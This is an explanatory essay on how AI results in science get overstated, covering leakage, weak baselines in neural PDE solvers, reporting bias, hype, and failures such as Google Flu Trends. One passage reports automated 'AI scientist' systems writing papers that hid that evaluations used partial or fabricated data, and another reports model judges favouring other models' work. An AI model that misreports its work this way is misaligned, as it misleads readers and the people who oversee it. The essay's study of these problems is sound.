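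Testing the model on the held-back enzymes could not reveal any of this, because their functions were already known. A model that learns from labelled examples can only choose among the labels it has seen, so giving a known label to another member of the same family is a different problem from discovering a function that nobody has described. The test fairly measured performance on the first problem (though Thomas mentions signs of leakage there too), but the paper's headline claim was about the second. The original paper had about 22,000 views, far more than the preprint that corrected it. Some wrong labels also end up in UniProt, and developers may train later models on them.

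### A slow opponent

Engineers describe moving air and water with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity such as pressure changes over time to how it varies from place to place. Most of these equations can't be solved exactly, so a program called a solver calculates an approximate solution, typically at the points of a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate solution but takes longer to compute. Many teams have trained neural networks to produce the solution faster.

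Suppose an old solver takes 1,000 seconds to simulate the airflow around a wing, and a neural network takes one second. The network's developers report a 1,000-fold speed-up. But a modern algorithm can match the old solver's accuracy in 20 seconds. The network is also less accurate than the old solver, and the modern algorithm can reach the network's accuracy in 2 seconds by using a coarser grid, so at equal accuracy the network is only twice as fast.

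In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) propose two rules for fair comparisons. Researchers should compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the baseline should be a solver that is efficient for the equation in question. Without the first rule, they point out, one could prove that a solver is much faster than itself by running it on two different grids.

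McGreivy and Hakim searched for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a machine-learning solver with that of a standard one on equations related to fluids. They found 82, and in 76 of them the researchers said that their method was faster. Of those 76, 60 broke at least one rule for a fair comparison, 14 made a fair comparison, and two were doubtful. McGreivy and Hakim passed a paper whenever they were unsure, so harsh marking probably did not inflate the figure of 60.

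They also repeated ten of the results, mostly from highly cited papers, with stronger baselines. In seven of the ten, the standard solver beat the machine-learning one. One 1,000-fold speed-up shrank to 7-fold, and a model reported as 24 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower. Larger claimed gains tended to come with weaker baselines. The papers that followed both rules reported gains such as 2-fold and 4-fold.

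Even a fair 2-fold speed-up leaves out the time spent building the network. Suppose the developers of the wing model need 1,000 simulations as training data, at 2 seconds each, and then 8,000 seconds of training. They have spent 10,000 seconds before anyone can use the network, which then saves one second per simulation. It saves time overall only after 10,000 simulations, which might suit a company testing tens of thousands of wing variations but not an engineer who needs a dozen.

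In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this break-even point for fluid seeping through a porous material such as rock. For errors below 1%, the network saved time only after more than 30,000 queries. They also recalculated the speedup for the showcase application of one of the best-known networks of this kind. Its developers had reported that each query ran 440 times faster, but the overall speedup was about 1.5-fold when all the computing time was counted.

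Most replies to McGreivy and Hakim accepted their finding but disagreed about what it meant for the future. Lorena Barba, a professor at George Washington University, had made a similar complaint in a 2023 talk, where she compared one claim of a 1,000-fold speed-up with a standard solver said to be 7,000 times faster. McGreivy writes in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* that she welcomed the review as solid evidence for her concerns. Stephan Hoyer, who led a Google Research team that had independently reached similar conclusions, said the review summed up why he had left the subject for weather and climate modelling, where machine learning seemed more promising.

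Brandstetter (2024), in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, agreed that fair comparison had proved difficult and called for harder test problems, but still considered the direction promising. He argued that AI might do better on complex industrial problems than on the simple ones in the review. Brandstetter has a stake in the question, since he co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulation and one of the ten solvers that McGreivy and Hakim retested was his. But his point about the evidence is fair, because the retests mostly used one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, for which mathematicians have spent decades refining standard solvers.

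Huang and colleagues provide a little evidence against him. When they moved to a finer grid, the network's break-even point rose from about 30,000 queries to about 900,000. The network took longer to run on the finer grid but was no more accurate, because its accuracy depended on its training data. The standard solver could therefore match it on a coarse grid. But the flow they tested was simple, and the result might differ for irregular shapes or turbulence.

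### Failures in the drawer

Published results can be inflated even when no single study contains a mistake. Suppose that 20 teams each test a new method that is exactly as good as the old one, which is known to be right 70% of the time. Each team has a small test set, so its score varies by chance, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 2 percentage points. About ten teams will find that the new method scores higher than the old one. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be 73.7%, nearly two standard deviations too high. If only the team with that score publishes, readers will see an apparent gain of almost four points and no published study that contradicts it.

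A single team can produce the same effect. Training a model involves random choices determined by a number called a seed, so a team can train the same model with ten seeds and report the best score. Roth found that this raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, more than most real improvements to a well-established method, and that the score rose on 92% of datasets. The gain vanished in datasets of about 5,000 examples, where chance matters less. Much applied research has fewer examples to work with, for instance because a disease is rare.

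McGreivy and Hakim looked for signs of this selection in their own field. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for partial differential equations, they found 232 whose abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these abstracts, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only good results, and none mentioned only bad ones. Some researchers gave running times for only some of the equations they solved. Others compared their method with a strong baseline in the main text and a weak one in the abstract.

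McGreivy and Hakim's best evidence comes from physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs. A PINN is a network that takes a place and a time and returns a value such as the pressure at that point. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network until its output comes close to satisfying the equation, so nobody has to supply solved examples. Specialists know that PINNs are much slower than standard solvers at ordinary simulation. McGreivy and Hakim therefore left them out of the count of 76 and used a random sample of 60 PINN papers on fluid equations as a comparison group. In 80% of the 76 papers, the abstract compared the method's speed, or the computation it needed, with that of a standard solver. Only 8% of the PINN papers had this comparison in the abstract, and only 12% had it anywhere.

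A researcher who works on physics-informed neural networks might reply that speed was never the method's appeal. McGreivy and Hakim concede that their evidence suggests reporting bias but does not prove it. But whatever the motive, someone who read only these abstracts would conclude that neural networks nearly always beat standard solvers.

In 2018, McGreivy, a doctoral student in plasma physics at Princeton, switched to machine learning, partly to speed up research and partly for the salaries. The next summer he tried physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). The paper that introduced them showed good results on a range of equations. He replaced one of its examples, a simplified equation of fluid flow, with a similarly simple equation for plasma, and the output looked nothing like the exact solution. After a lot of tuning he got something that looked right, but on a slightly harder equation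 no amount of tuning helped. A friend at another university had also tried PINNs and failed.

The inventors of PINNs had also noticed that settings that worked well for one equation could fail for another, but they included no failures in their paper. McGreivy published his own failures only as a poster at an obscure conference. By his account, it took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how PINNs fail. That paper now has almost 1,000 citations, which suggests that many others had struggled in private. The original PINN paper has about 14,000.

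The remaining dispute is about how well PINNs solve inverse problems. An ordinary simulation might calculate how heat will spread through a known material, whereas solving an inverse problem could mean using measured temperatures to work out the material's unknown properties. Advocates call PINNs "particularly effective" for such problems. McGreivy and Hakim wrote that PINNs had had some success but did not seem to outperform grid-based methods, and McGreivy has since said that he does not know which side is right.

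Both sides could be partly right, because a PINN can recover a material's properties correctly and still be a worse choice than an older method. Huang and colleagues name the methods it would have to beat. One searches for the properties that make a standard solver reproduce the measurements, and another, data assimilation, corrects a running simulation with observations. They consider a claim about PINNs weaker if the researchers left out such a comparison, so part of the dispute is again about baselines.

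### Are the errors becoming rarer?

The Princeton list grew from 294 papers to 648, but this does not show whether the error rate has changed, because reviewers keep adding old papers as they find errors in them. Finding out would require the same count on comparable papers from different years.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and track whether researchers share what others need to check their work. The share of experimental papers that provided both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and the rise began before the conferences introduced reporting checklists. They estimate that the share of reproducible results rose from 28% to 64%.

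The improvement in sharing is large and well documented. The estimate of reproducibility is much less certain, since it applies success rates from only 22 earlier attempts to repeat a result. Sharing also doesn't make a result correct, because anyone who re-runs a program with data leakage will get the same inflated score. These conferences are for people who develop AI methods, and their habits may not have spread to the chemists and doctors who use those methods.

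Recent audits in applied fields still find the old errors. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports on an audit of 51 datasets, which found training examples in the test data and conflicting labels in many of them. These flaws can change which method seems to work best. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites Fazekas and Kovács, who checked 100 highly cited papers and found performance figures inconsistent with each other in about 30% of them.

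Weak baselines also remain a problem. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) attributes them partly to researchers from outside fluid mechanics not knowing which solvers are fastest, and notes that some of the affected papers have thousands of citations. In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues list weak baselines and reporting bias among the field's problems and offer shared tests whose answers researchers cannot see.

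Claims about accuracy seem to hold up better than claims about speed. Huang and colleagues examined three methods closely and found that the claims about accuracy on familiar kinds of problem were at least partly sound, while the claims about speed, efficiency or new kinds of problem had the weakest support. When they rebuilt one well-known network, its errors were 30% to 40% smaller than its inventors had reported. Another network's errors were 1.8 to 40 times as large as published on every nontrivial case.

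Kapoor and Narayanan expect the problem to get worse before it gets better, because researchers in many fields are adopting AI faster than they can learn to check it. They are hopeful because most of the errors are avoidable once people know about them, and because checking a study usually takes only its code and data. Psychologists, by contrast, have to recruit new volunteers to check an experiment.

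### Language models as a source of optimism

Scientists now also use language models to suggest hypotheses, write papers and judge ideas, and the models may add their own bias. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took research questions from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and asked 26 models to propose hypotheses. Then 6,749 scientists who had written those papers rated the proposals.

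The team looked closely at null hypotheses, which are predictions that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular supplement does not improve memory. A field learns that promising ideas are wrong by testing such predictions. The scientists had proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of their papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed one, none of the models did.

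Models were also more lenient than the scientists, who gave weak ideas low marks, and rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. They also gave higher ratings to the work of other models. On a nine-point scale for novelty, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-generated hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the scientists' hypotheses 4.36, a difference that the scientists' ratings did not support. If laboratories use such models to choose which ideas to pursue, AI's ideas will look better than they are.

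These findings call for caution. The scientists had preliminary results and experience that the models lacked, which may have helped them predict where there would be no effect, although the gap remained when the models had more background or could search the web. The models used as judges date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The judges' leniency may also be fixable. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and given two biology hypotheses, it correctly picked the one a scientist had found more novel 69% of the time. Conference reviewers agreed with each other 61% of the time on a similar test with submitted papers.

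Bao and colleagues also searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science for statements that something had no effect. The share of abstracts without such a statement had been falling before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and rose afterwards. The timing fits the survey, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause, since scientists may have turned to topics where null results are rarer.

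The models learn from published papers, which may explain some of the bias. Chauhan (2026) reports in *Dead Science Walking* that about 92% of psychologists' published hypotheses appear to succeed, but that about 36% of results held up when others repeated 100 psychology studies. A system that learns from the literature would therefore predict success far too often. Chauhan estimates that AI systems that search the literature, write papers and review them could roughly double the distortion, but acknowledges that the factors behind this estimate are educated guesses.

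*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested such automated "AI scientists" on data with 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. No honest method can be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively, so a higher score would be a sign of leakage. One of the systems, AI Scientist v2, showed none of the kinds of leakage tested for. But some of the papers that the AI systems wrote did not disclose that the evaluation had used only part of the data, or data that the system had made up, so a human reader could not have known.

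AI can also help with checking. No team could have read the 56,800 conference papers by hand. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to score how far each claim in a paper's abstract and introduction goes beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper. In a small trial, the scores used to train the models agreed fairly well with the judgement of two specialists. A tool like this could catch an abstract that claims more than the experiments show. It would not have caught the civil-war papers, because their claims matched their reported results and those results were wrong.

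## How a result on one task becomes a promise about a field

Even a sound study shows only how a model performed on the task tested. Making a promise about medicine or chemistry from that result requires assuming that the success will carry over to untested tasks. Philosophers and computer scientists have warned about that assumption since the 1960s, though some of their warnings have proved wrong.

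### The monkey and the moon

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program called SHRDLU that obeyed typed English orders to move simulated toy blocks. Some leading AI researchers hoped to reach ordinary conversation by building more small worlds like this one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this was a mistake, which he later called the first-step fallacy. In "A History of First Step Fallacies" (2012) he described it as the belief that AI researchers have been moving along a continuum since their earliest programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards the goal. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

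A result on one task supports a promise about a field only if the field's other problems are similar to that task. SHRDLU worked because Winograd could write down everything the program needed to know about a few blocks. Nobody could do that for a hospital, and the method did not extend far beyond the blocks.

The assumption that a first step leads to further ones has held up much better for neural networks. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's errors fall smoothly and predictably as developers give it more data, computing power and connections, so people could now measure the progress Dreyfus had doubted. Models trained mainly to continue a text went on to translate, write software and solve very hard mathematics problems. Anyone who had applied Dreyfus's warning to the language models of 2020 would have badly underestimated them. He was still right about SHRDLU,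 whose hand-written rules did not lead to today's systems. Early success is good evidence of further progress when the same method keeps improving on harder cases, but weak evidence when each new case needs a new program.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed Dreyfus's point first among four fallacies in "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021). She also warned against assuming that tasks are as easy or hard for machines as they are for people. Later events have mostly supported her, because AI has solved famous mathematical problems but still gives uneven results in routine purchasing work.

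Another item on Mitchell's list has held up less well. She doubted that intelligence could be separated from a body and its experience of the world, yet systems without bodies now write, argue and prove theorems. Her doubt may still apply to physical work, including much laboratory work.

### Names that promise too much

The remaining fallacy on Mitchell's list is the "wishful mnemonic", a label that describes what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. The AI researcher Drew McDermott named it in a 1976 article, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". If a programmer calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND", readers, and possibly the programmer, will believe that it understands before it has done anything. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that. He also criticized the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program. He thought it solved puzzles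 rather stupidly and that much of the excitement about it came from its name.

Mitchell found the same habit in modern benchmarks, whose names refer to "reading comprehension" or "language understanding". The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) argues that researchers who choose such human terms become marketers whether they mean to or not, and recommends replacing the terms with descriptions precise enough to test.

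Some ambiguous words already have a technical test. LaCroix and colleagues give the example of "introspection", which researchers use when a language model correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model can't work out, even with access to the first model's training data. The definition is clear, but few people outside the field would guess it from the word. LaCroix and colleagues use "glosslighting" for the general practice of benefiting from a word's everyday meaning and retreating to the technical one when someone objects. They make the same complaint about "hallucination", which suggests a mind that misperceives, and "alignment", which suggests moral harmony but in practice often means training a model on people's stated preferences.

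Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) note that a large body of scholarship and journalism treats talk of AI's capabilities as hype meant to manipulate the public. LaCroix and colleagues don't require that motive. They consider the use of a word strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even when the speaker is sincere. Their account seems closer to how most hype arises, but it also makes the accusation very easy to make. Physicists also give "work" and "force" narrow meanings without being accused of hype.

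McDermott's test of replacing a flattering name with a meaningless one is fairer, and its results have changed. If OpenAI called its best model G0034, the model would still solve problems that mathematicians could not, so claims about proving theorems pass the test. A claim that a model "understands" a disease might not, until someone says what the model can do for a patient.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the field's name to a grant proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. According to LaCroix and colleagues, McCarthy wanted a name that would attract funding and distinguish his approach from cybernetics, a rival programme that studied feedback and control.

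### Promises that turn into obligations

Sociologists of expectations study the effects of such promises, whether or not they are true. Harro van Lente described the basic mechanism in his 1993 book *Promising Technology*. He later surveyed the subject with Mads Borup, Nik Brown and Kornelia Konrad in "The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology" (2006).

Suppose a chemistry laboratory promises that AI will find better battery materials. A ministry believes it and creates a programme for AI in chemistry, with funding, deadlines and targets, so the laboratory is now required to deliver what it promised. A second laboratory, which had no plans to use AI, sees the funding and promises something similar, perhaps slightly more ambitious. Soon a chemist who promises nothing looks out of date. Nobody has lied and everyone has acted sensibly, but the promise now has far more support than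 the evidence justifies.

The mechanism can also make a promise come true. Van Lente and Arie Rip cited Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers treated the forecast as a target because they expected their rivals to meet it, and for decades the industry met it.

Borup and colleagues also observed that the people closest to a technology tend to know its uncertainties best, while people further from it, including many who pay for it, are often more confident. A warning in a paper's discussion section has to pass through several people to reach a minister, and they have less reason to repeat it than the researchers who wrote it.

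Rivalry is easiest to see among the AI companies. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) identifies a staged battle between technology giants as part of how ChatGPT became a sensation. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves examines the largest promise, a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. He calls it "deep hype" because it concerns a distant and undefined future, so nobody can check it now, and it can hold attention and investment for much longer than an ordinary product launch. Drawing on van Lente's later work, he adds that vague technologies recover from disappointment more easily than specific ones, since their makers can change what the promise was about. A promise of insulin in pill form is harder to redefine, because the company either produces the pill or doesn't.

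Belsunces Gonçalves is persuasive about how vagueness protects a promise, but less so when he treats the feasibility of such systems as little more than a fiction that investors share. Many of the intermediate claims were specific, and by Todd's scoring, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about them.

### What scientists gain

Scientists have reasons to join in besides the hope of funding. The largest measurement of these rewards is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model used titles and abstracts to identify 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as research that used AI. On a sample labelled by experts, the model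 scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for those who did not. Teams that used AI were also smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior members, with an average of 1.99 instead of 2.89.

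Some of this gap must come from who chooses to use AI. A scientist in a rich laboratory with plenty of data would probably publish more even without it. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI users, which rules out part of the problem, but matching on past publications can't account for ambition or a good supervisor. The size of the gap therefore doesn't reliably show how much AI would help a given scientist. Young researchers do see roughly this gap around them, though, and that may be what drives their choices.

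To measure the range of topics, the team converted each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared the areas covered by equal samples of AI papers and other papers. The AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller area, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of some two hundred sub-fields. Scientists also engaged with each other's work 22% less when it used AI. Popularity and funding priorities explained almost none of the clustering. The supply of data explained much more, since AI users went where data was already plentiful.

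Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that adopting AI "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study. Their comparison supports the narrower claim that AI papers cluster a little more than other papers do. The range of topics across science would shrink only if AI papers replaced more varied ones, and at 0.75% of the total they can't have replaced many. Going from the narrower claim to the broader one is a small step, but it is the same kind of step that turns a benchmark score into a promise. Most of the papers also predate today's language models, whose users may behave differently.

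*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more positive, reporting that papers that used AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and were cited more. The benefit depended heavily on whether researchers had adapted AI to their own field or simply applied it. Both studies could be right, since papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still rely on the same few datasets.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined the same crowding inside computer science. They analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025, taking the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract. They then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally attention was spread across keywords each year, from 0 (every keyword gets the same attention) to 1 (one keyword gets it all). The coefficient barely moved until 2017,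 the year researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Over the next eight years it rose from 0.26 to 0.33. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55%, and of the 918,862 times researchers changed subfield, 53.8% were moves into AI. Most of the movers were in mid-career and already fairly successful.

Peer reviewers seem to have struggled to keep up. Across 73,089 reviews, their average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Fewer checks by people who know the subject would make it easier to publish papers with errors such as leaked data and weak baselines.

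Lu and colleagues also tracked ideas over time, counting a noun as a live idea while it appeared in at least ten papers a year and as dead after three years' absence. Each of three breakthroughs (the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer, and large language models) brought a burst of new ideas. The number of live ideas then fell below the level the burst had seemed able to support, slightly after AlexNet and steeply after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a big success uses up the variety of ideas that the next one would come from.

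The narrowing is well measured, but the conclusion is more speculative. Nouns are a rough proxy for ideas, and three breakthroughs are a small sample. A bigger problem for the theory is that large language models took off during the narrowing, and progress since then has been faster than almost anyone forecast. Lu and colleagues could answer that those models exploited the Transformer, and that the harm will appear when the next breakthrough is due. They may be right, but they accept that too few years have passed since 2022 to settle it. Their study is also not an independent check on the one by Hao and colleagues, because the sociologist James Evans, who is affiliated with Google, worked on both.

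### A thousand scientists nobody could find

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described an experiment in which a large American company gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in randomly chosen waves. Teams with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patent applications and produced 17% more product prototypes. The paper also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the weakest third gained little, and that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

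The study offered evidence that people had been missing. It had random assignment, a real company and results all the way to products, whereas most studies of AI in science counted papers or benchmark scores. The *Wall Street Journal* ran a long article about it, in which two eminent MIT economists praised the work. David Autor said he was "floored". Daron Acemoglu had just shared a Nobel prize and was known for expecting only modest economic gains from AI, so readers had good reason to take his approval seriously. The paper had not yet passed peer review and covered only one company and one type of tool, but researchers and commentators were soon citing the 44% in arguments about science in general.

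In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience of materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who passed them to the university. In May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be removed from the public archive where Toner-Rodgers had posted it. He was no longer at MIT. The university cited student privacy and did not publish its review's findings, so exactly what happened is not publicly known.

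Some warning signs had been visible from the start. Few companies employ over a thousand people to invent materials, and fewer still would randomise their work and hand the records to a student. Materials scientists were better placed than economists to notice this, but the paper circulated mainly among economists and people interested in AI policy. They could judge the statistics, which were well done, but couldn't check the company, which the paper left unnamed, as is common in economics.

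The withdrawal removes one piece of evidence that AI speeds up research, but it is not evidence that AI doesn't. Anyone who cites it as proof that AI is useless in the laboratory is also overgeneralizing.

### The promises of 2026

MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects much larger promises about science from the heads of three leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a "golden era for scientific discovery" in the next ten years, and a "new Renaissance". Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted triumphs including "fixing the climate" and "the discovery of all of physics". Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

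Amodei's promise is the most specific, and its wording has changed. In an October 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", his timeline began only once "powerful AI" existed, meaning systems better than Nobel prizewinners in most fields. *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that he also set different goals for different diseases. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its seven co-founders told investors that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" cancer and other diseases. In a video for the same investors, released on November 10, 2026, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026). A post on X, viewed more than two million times, shortened this to a prediction that the four will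 be "cured in less than 10 years", with neither "I think" nor the condition about powerful AI.

In his essay, Amodei reasoned that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of broad tools, such as gene editing, and that a large population of very capable AI scientists could invent such tools perhaps ten times as fast. He acknowledged that clinical trials take years, but argued that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit, and that a drug with a large effect can be tested much faster. He also accepted that experiments and human institutions would limit the pace, so he predicted a tenfold gain rather than a hundredfold one.

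Doctors and drug makers disputed Amodei's ten-year timetable. Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in that time. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, objected that cancer is more than one disease and called the claim about mental illness "absolute fantasy". His comparison of Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, fails on the main point, because Holmes misrepresented what her machine could already do, whereas Amodei was making a forecast. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, summarises the view of drug executives and medical experts that AI can't skip trials or regulatory approval, so finding a drug faster won't necessarily get it to patients sooner.

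In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth (2026) argues that money and bureaucracy hold science back more than a shortage of tools, an objection that would stand even if the models were as good as Amodei hopes. American scientists spend roughly 45% of their time on administration, by one former official's estimate, and grant applications have grown from four pages in the 1950s to over a hundred. Researchers who must keep publishing choose safe projects, and Requarth reads the results of Hao and colleagues as a sign that AI helps them do more of the same. Anthropic's founders partly answer this objection when they say their models cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports from months to minutes, but a quicker report doesn't shorten the trial. And if every grant applicant writes faster, reviewers may just receive more applications.

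MIT FutureTech takes a middle position that the evidence supports fairly well. It considers the promised effect on science "directionally correct", because researchers' use of AI has been growing almost exponentially for over a decade, but it is cautious about the size of the effect. The company leaders' forecasts that Todd scored slipped by a factor of up to three. If Amodei's "less than a decade" slipped as much, it would become up to thirty years, which would still be an astonishing achievement. But Todd scored short-term forecasts about AI itself, and there is no evidence that the same factor applies to Alzheimer's disease.

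Intemann's view that the public needs stronger evidence than experts do fits an older idea in philosophy called "inductive risk", the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Many philosophers argue that how much evidence to demand should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Fleisher, a philosopher at Georgetown University, applied the term to AI hype in a 2026 conference paper, "Inductive Risk of AI Hype". For an investor who can spread money over many companies, wrongly believing Amodei means a bad investment, and wrongly doubting him means a missed one. A patient who puts off an unpleasant cancer treatment because a cure seems close could die as a result. A health ministry could cut its ordinary cancer programmes too early or fail to prepare for drugs that do arrive.

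Amodei at least named diseases and a date. By November 2036, his prediction can be checked against death records for cancer, which now kills around ten million people a year, to see whether the disease has become a thing of the past.

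## Tools that failed when they were put to use

Nobody can check Amodei's promise before 2036, but results already exist for several older promises about AI in flu estimates, COVID-19, sepsis alerts, cancer treatment and the future of radiologists. In some cases the model performed much worse than its published score. In others the model was reasonable but hospitals used it badly, or nobody had built what was promised.

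### Why a good score may not travel

The data a model is used on can differ from the data it was trained on, a problem researchers call distribution shift. Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia model on X-rays of its adult patients, and a clinic then uses the model for children, with an older X-ray machine. The children's lungs are smaller and the images grainier, so a rule that worked at the hospital may fail. A shift can also happen within one hospital, for example when a new virus arrives or doctors start ordering a blood test earlier. The model itself can cause a shift. If its alerts lead doctors to treat patients sooner, fewer of those patients will develop the predicted illness, and correct alerts will look like false alarms.

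Developers can't detect a shift by testing a model on X-rays held back from their own collection, because those X-rays come from the same machines and the same kind of patients. They need external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from places or times not used to build it. The pneumonia model might be right on 90% of the hospital's held-back X-rays and 75% of the clinic's. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) points out that hospitals differ in their patients, medical practice and record quality, so even a good result at the clinic would be weak evidence about a third site. A 2023 article by Ben Van Calster and three colleagues is titled "There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model".

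A model can also score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the illness. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of one institution's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the other's. The network could identify almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from, and that alone was a good guide to the diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.93 on held-back X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

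### Rare illnesses and false alarms

Even a model that performs exactly as well on the ward as in development can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people are in hospital and 50 of them (5%) will develop a dangerous infection. The model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the people who will fall ill, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves alone 90% of those who won't. So it flags 40 of the 50, but also 95 of the other 950. Staff get 135 alarms, and 40 of them, about 30%, are right. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value and calculate it from the prevalence, which is the proportion of people affected:

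positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the example, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or 29.6%. If the developers had tested the same model on 500 sick and 500 healthy people, it would have flagged 400 of the sick and 50 of the healthy, and 89% of its alarms would have been correct. They could report that figure honestly, and a nurse would still find that seven alarms in ten were false. When an illness is rare, improving specificity raises the share of correct alarms more than improving sensitivity does. Raising specificity from 90% to 95% would increase that share from 30% to 46%, while raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% would increase it only to 32%.

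Whether 30% is good enough depends on the burden alarms place on staff. Checking a chart is worth the effort if it may prevent a death, but staff who answer many false alarms start to dismiss the real ones too, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), published figures for the share of correct alerts from emergency-department sepsis systems range from 5.8% to 54%.

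### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, already counted those visits but published its figures a week or two late. Google promised estimates within about a day. In 2009 its team reported in *Nature* that for weeks not used in training, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is a perfect match.

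Google Flu Trends used search data to estimate doctor visits for flu-like illness. By February 2013 its estimates were more than twice as high as the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and two colleagues, found that the tool had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by chance. Others fit because they rise every winter. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, and the first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual season.

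Google then changed its search engine to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a fever. Both changes probably led people without flu to make more flu-related searches, a distribution shift that Google itself caused. Lazer and colleagues could not prove this because Google never published the 45 terms it used.

In "The Parable of Google Flu," Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's own late figures and the time of year. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. Most of the blame lies with the model and with engineers who updated it too rarely, and some with the idea that search data could replace ordinary counting.

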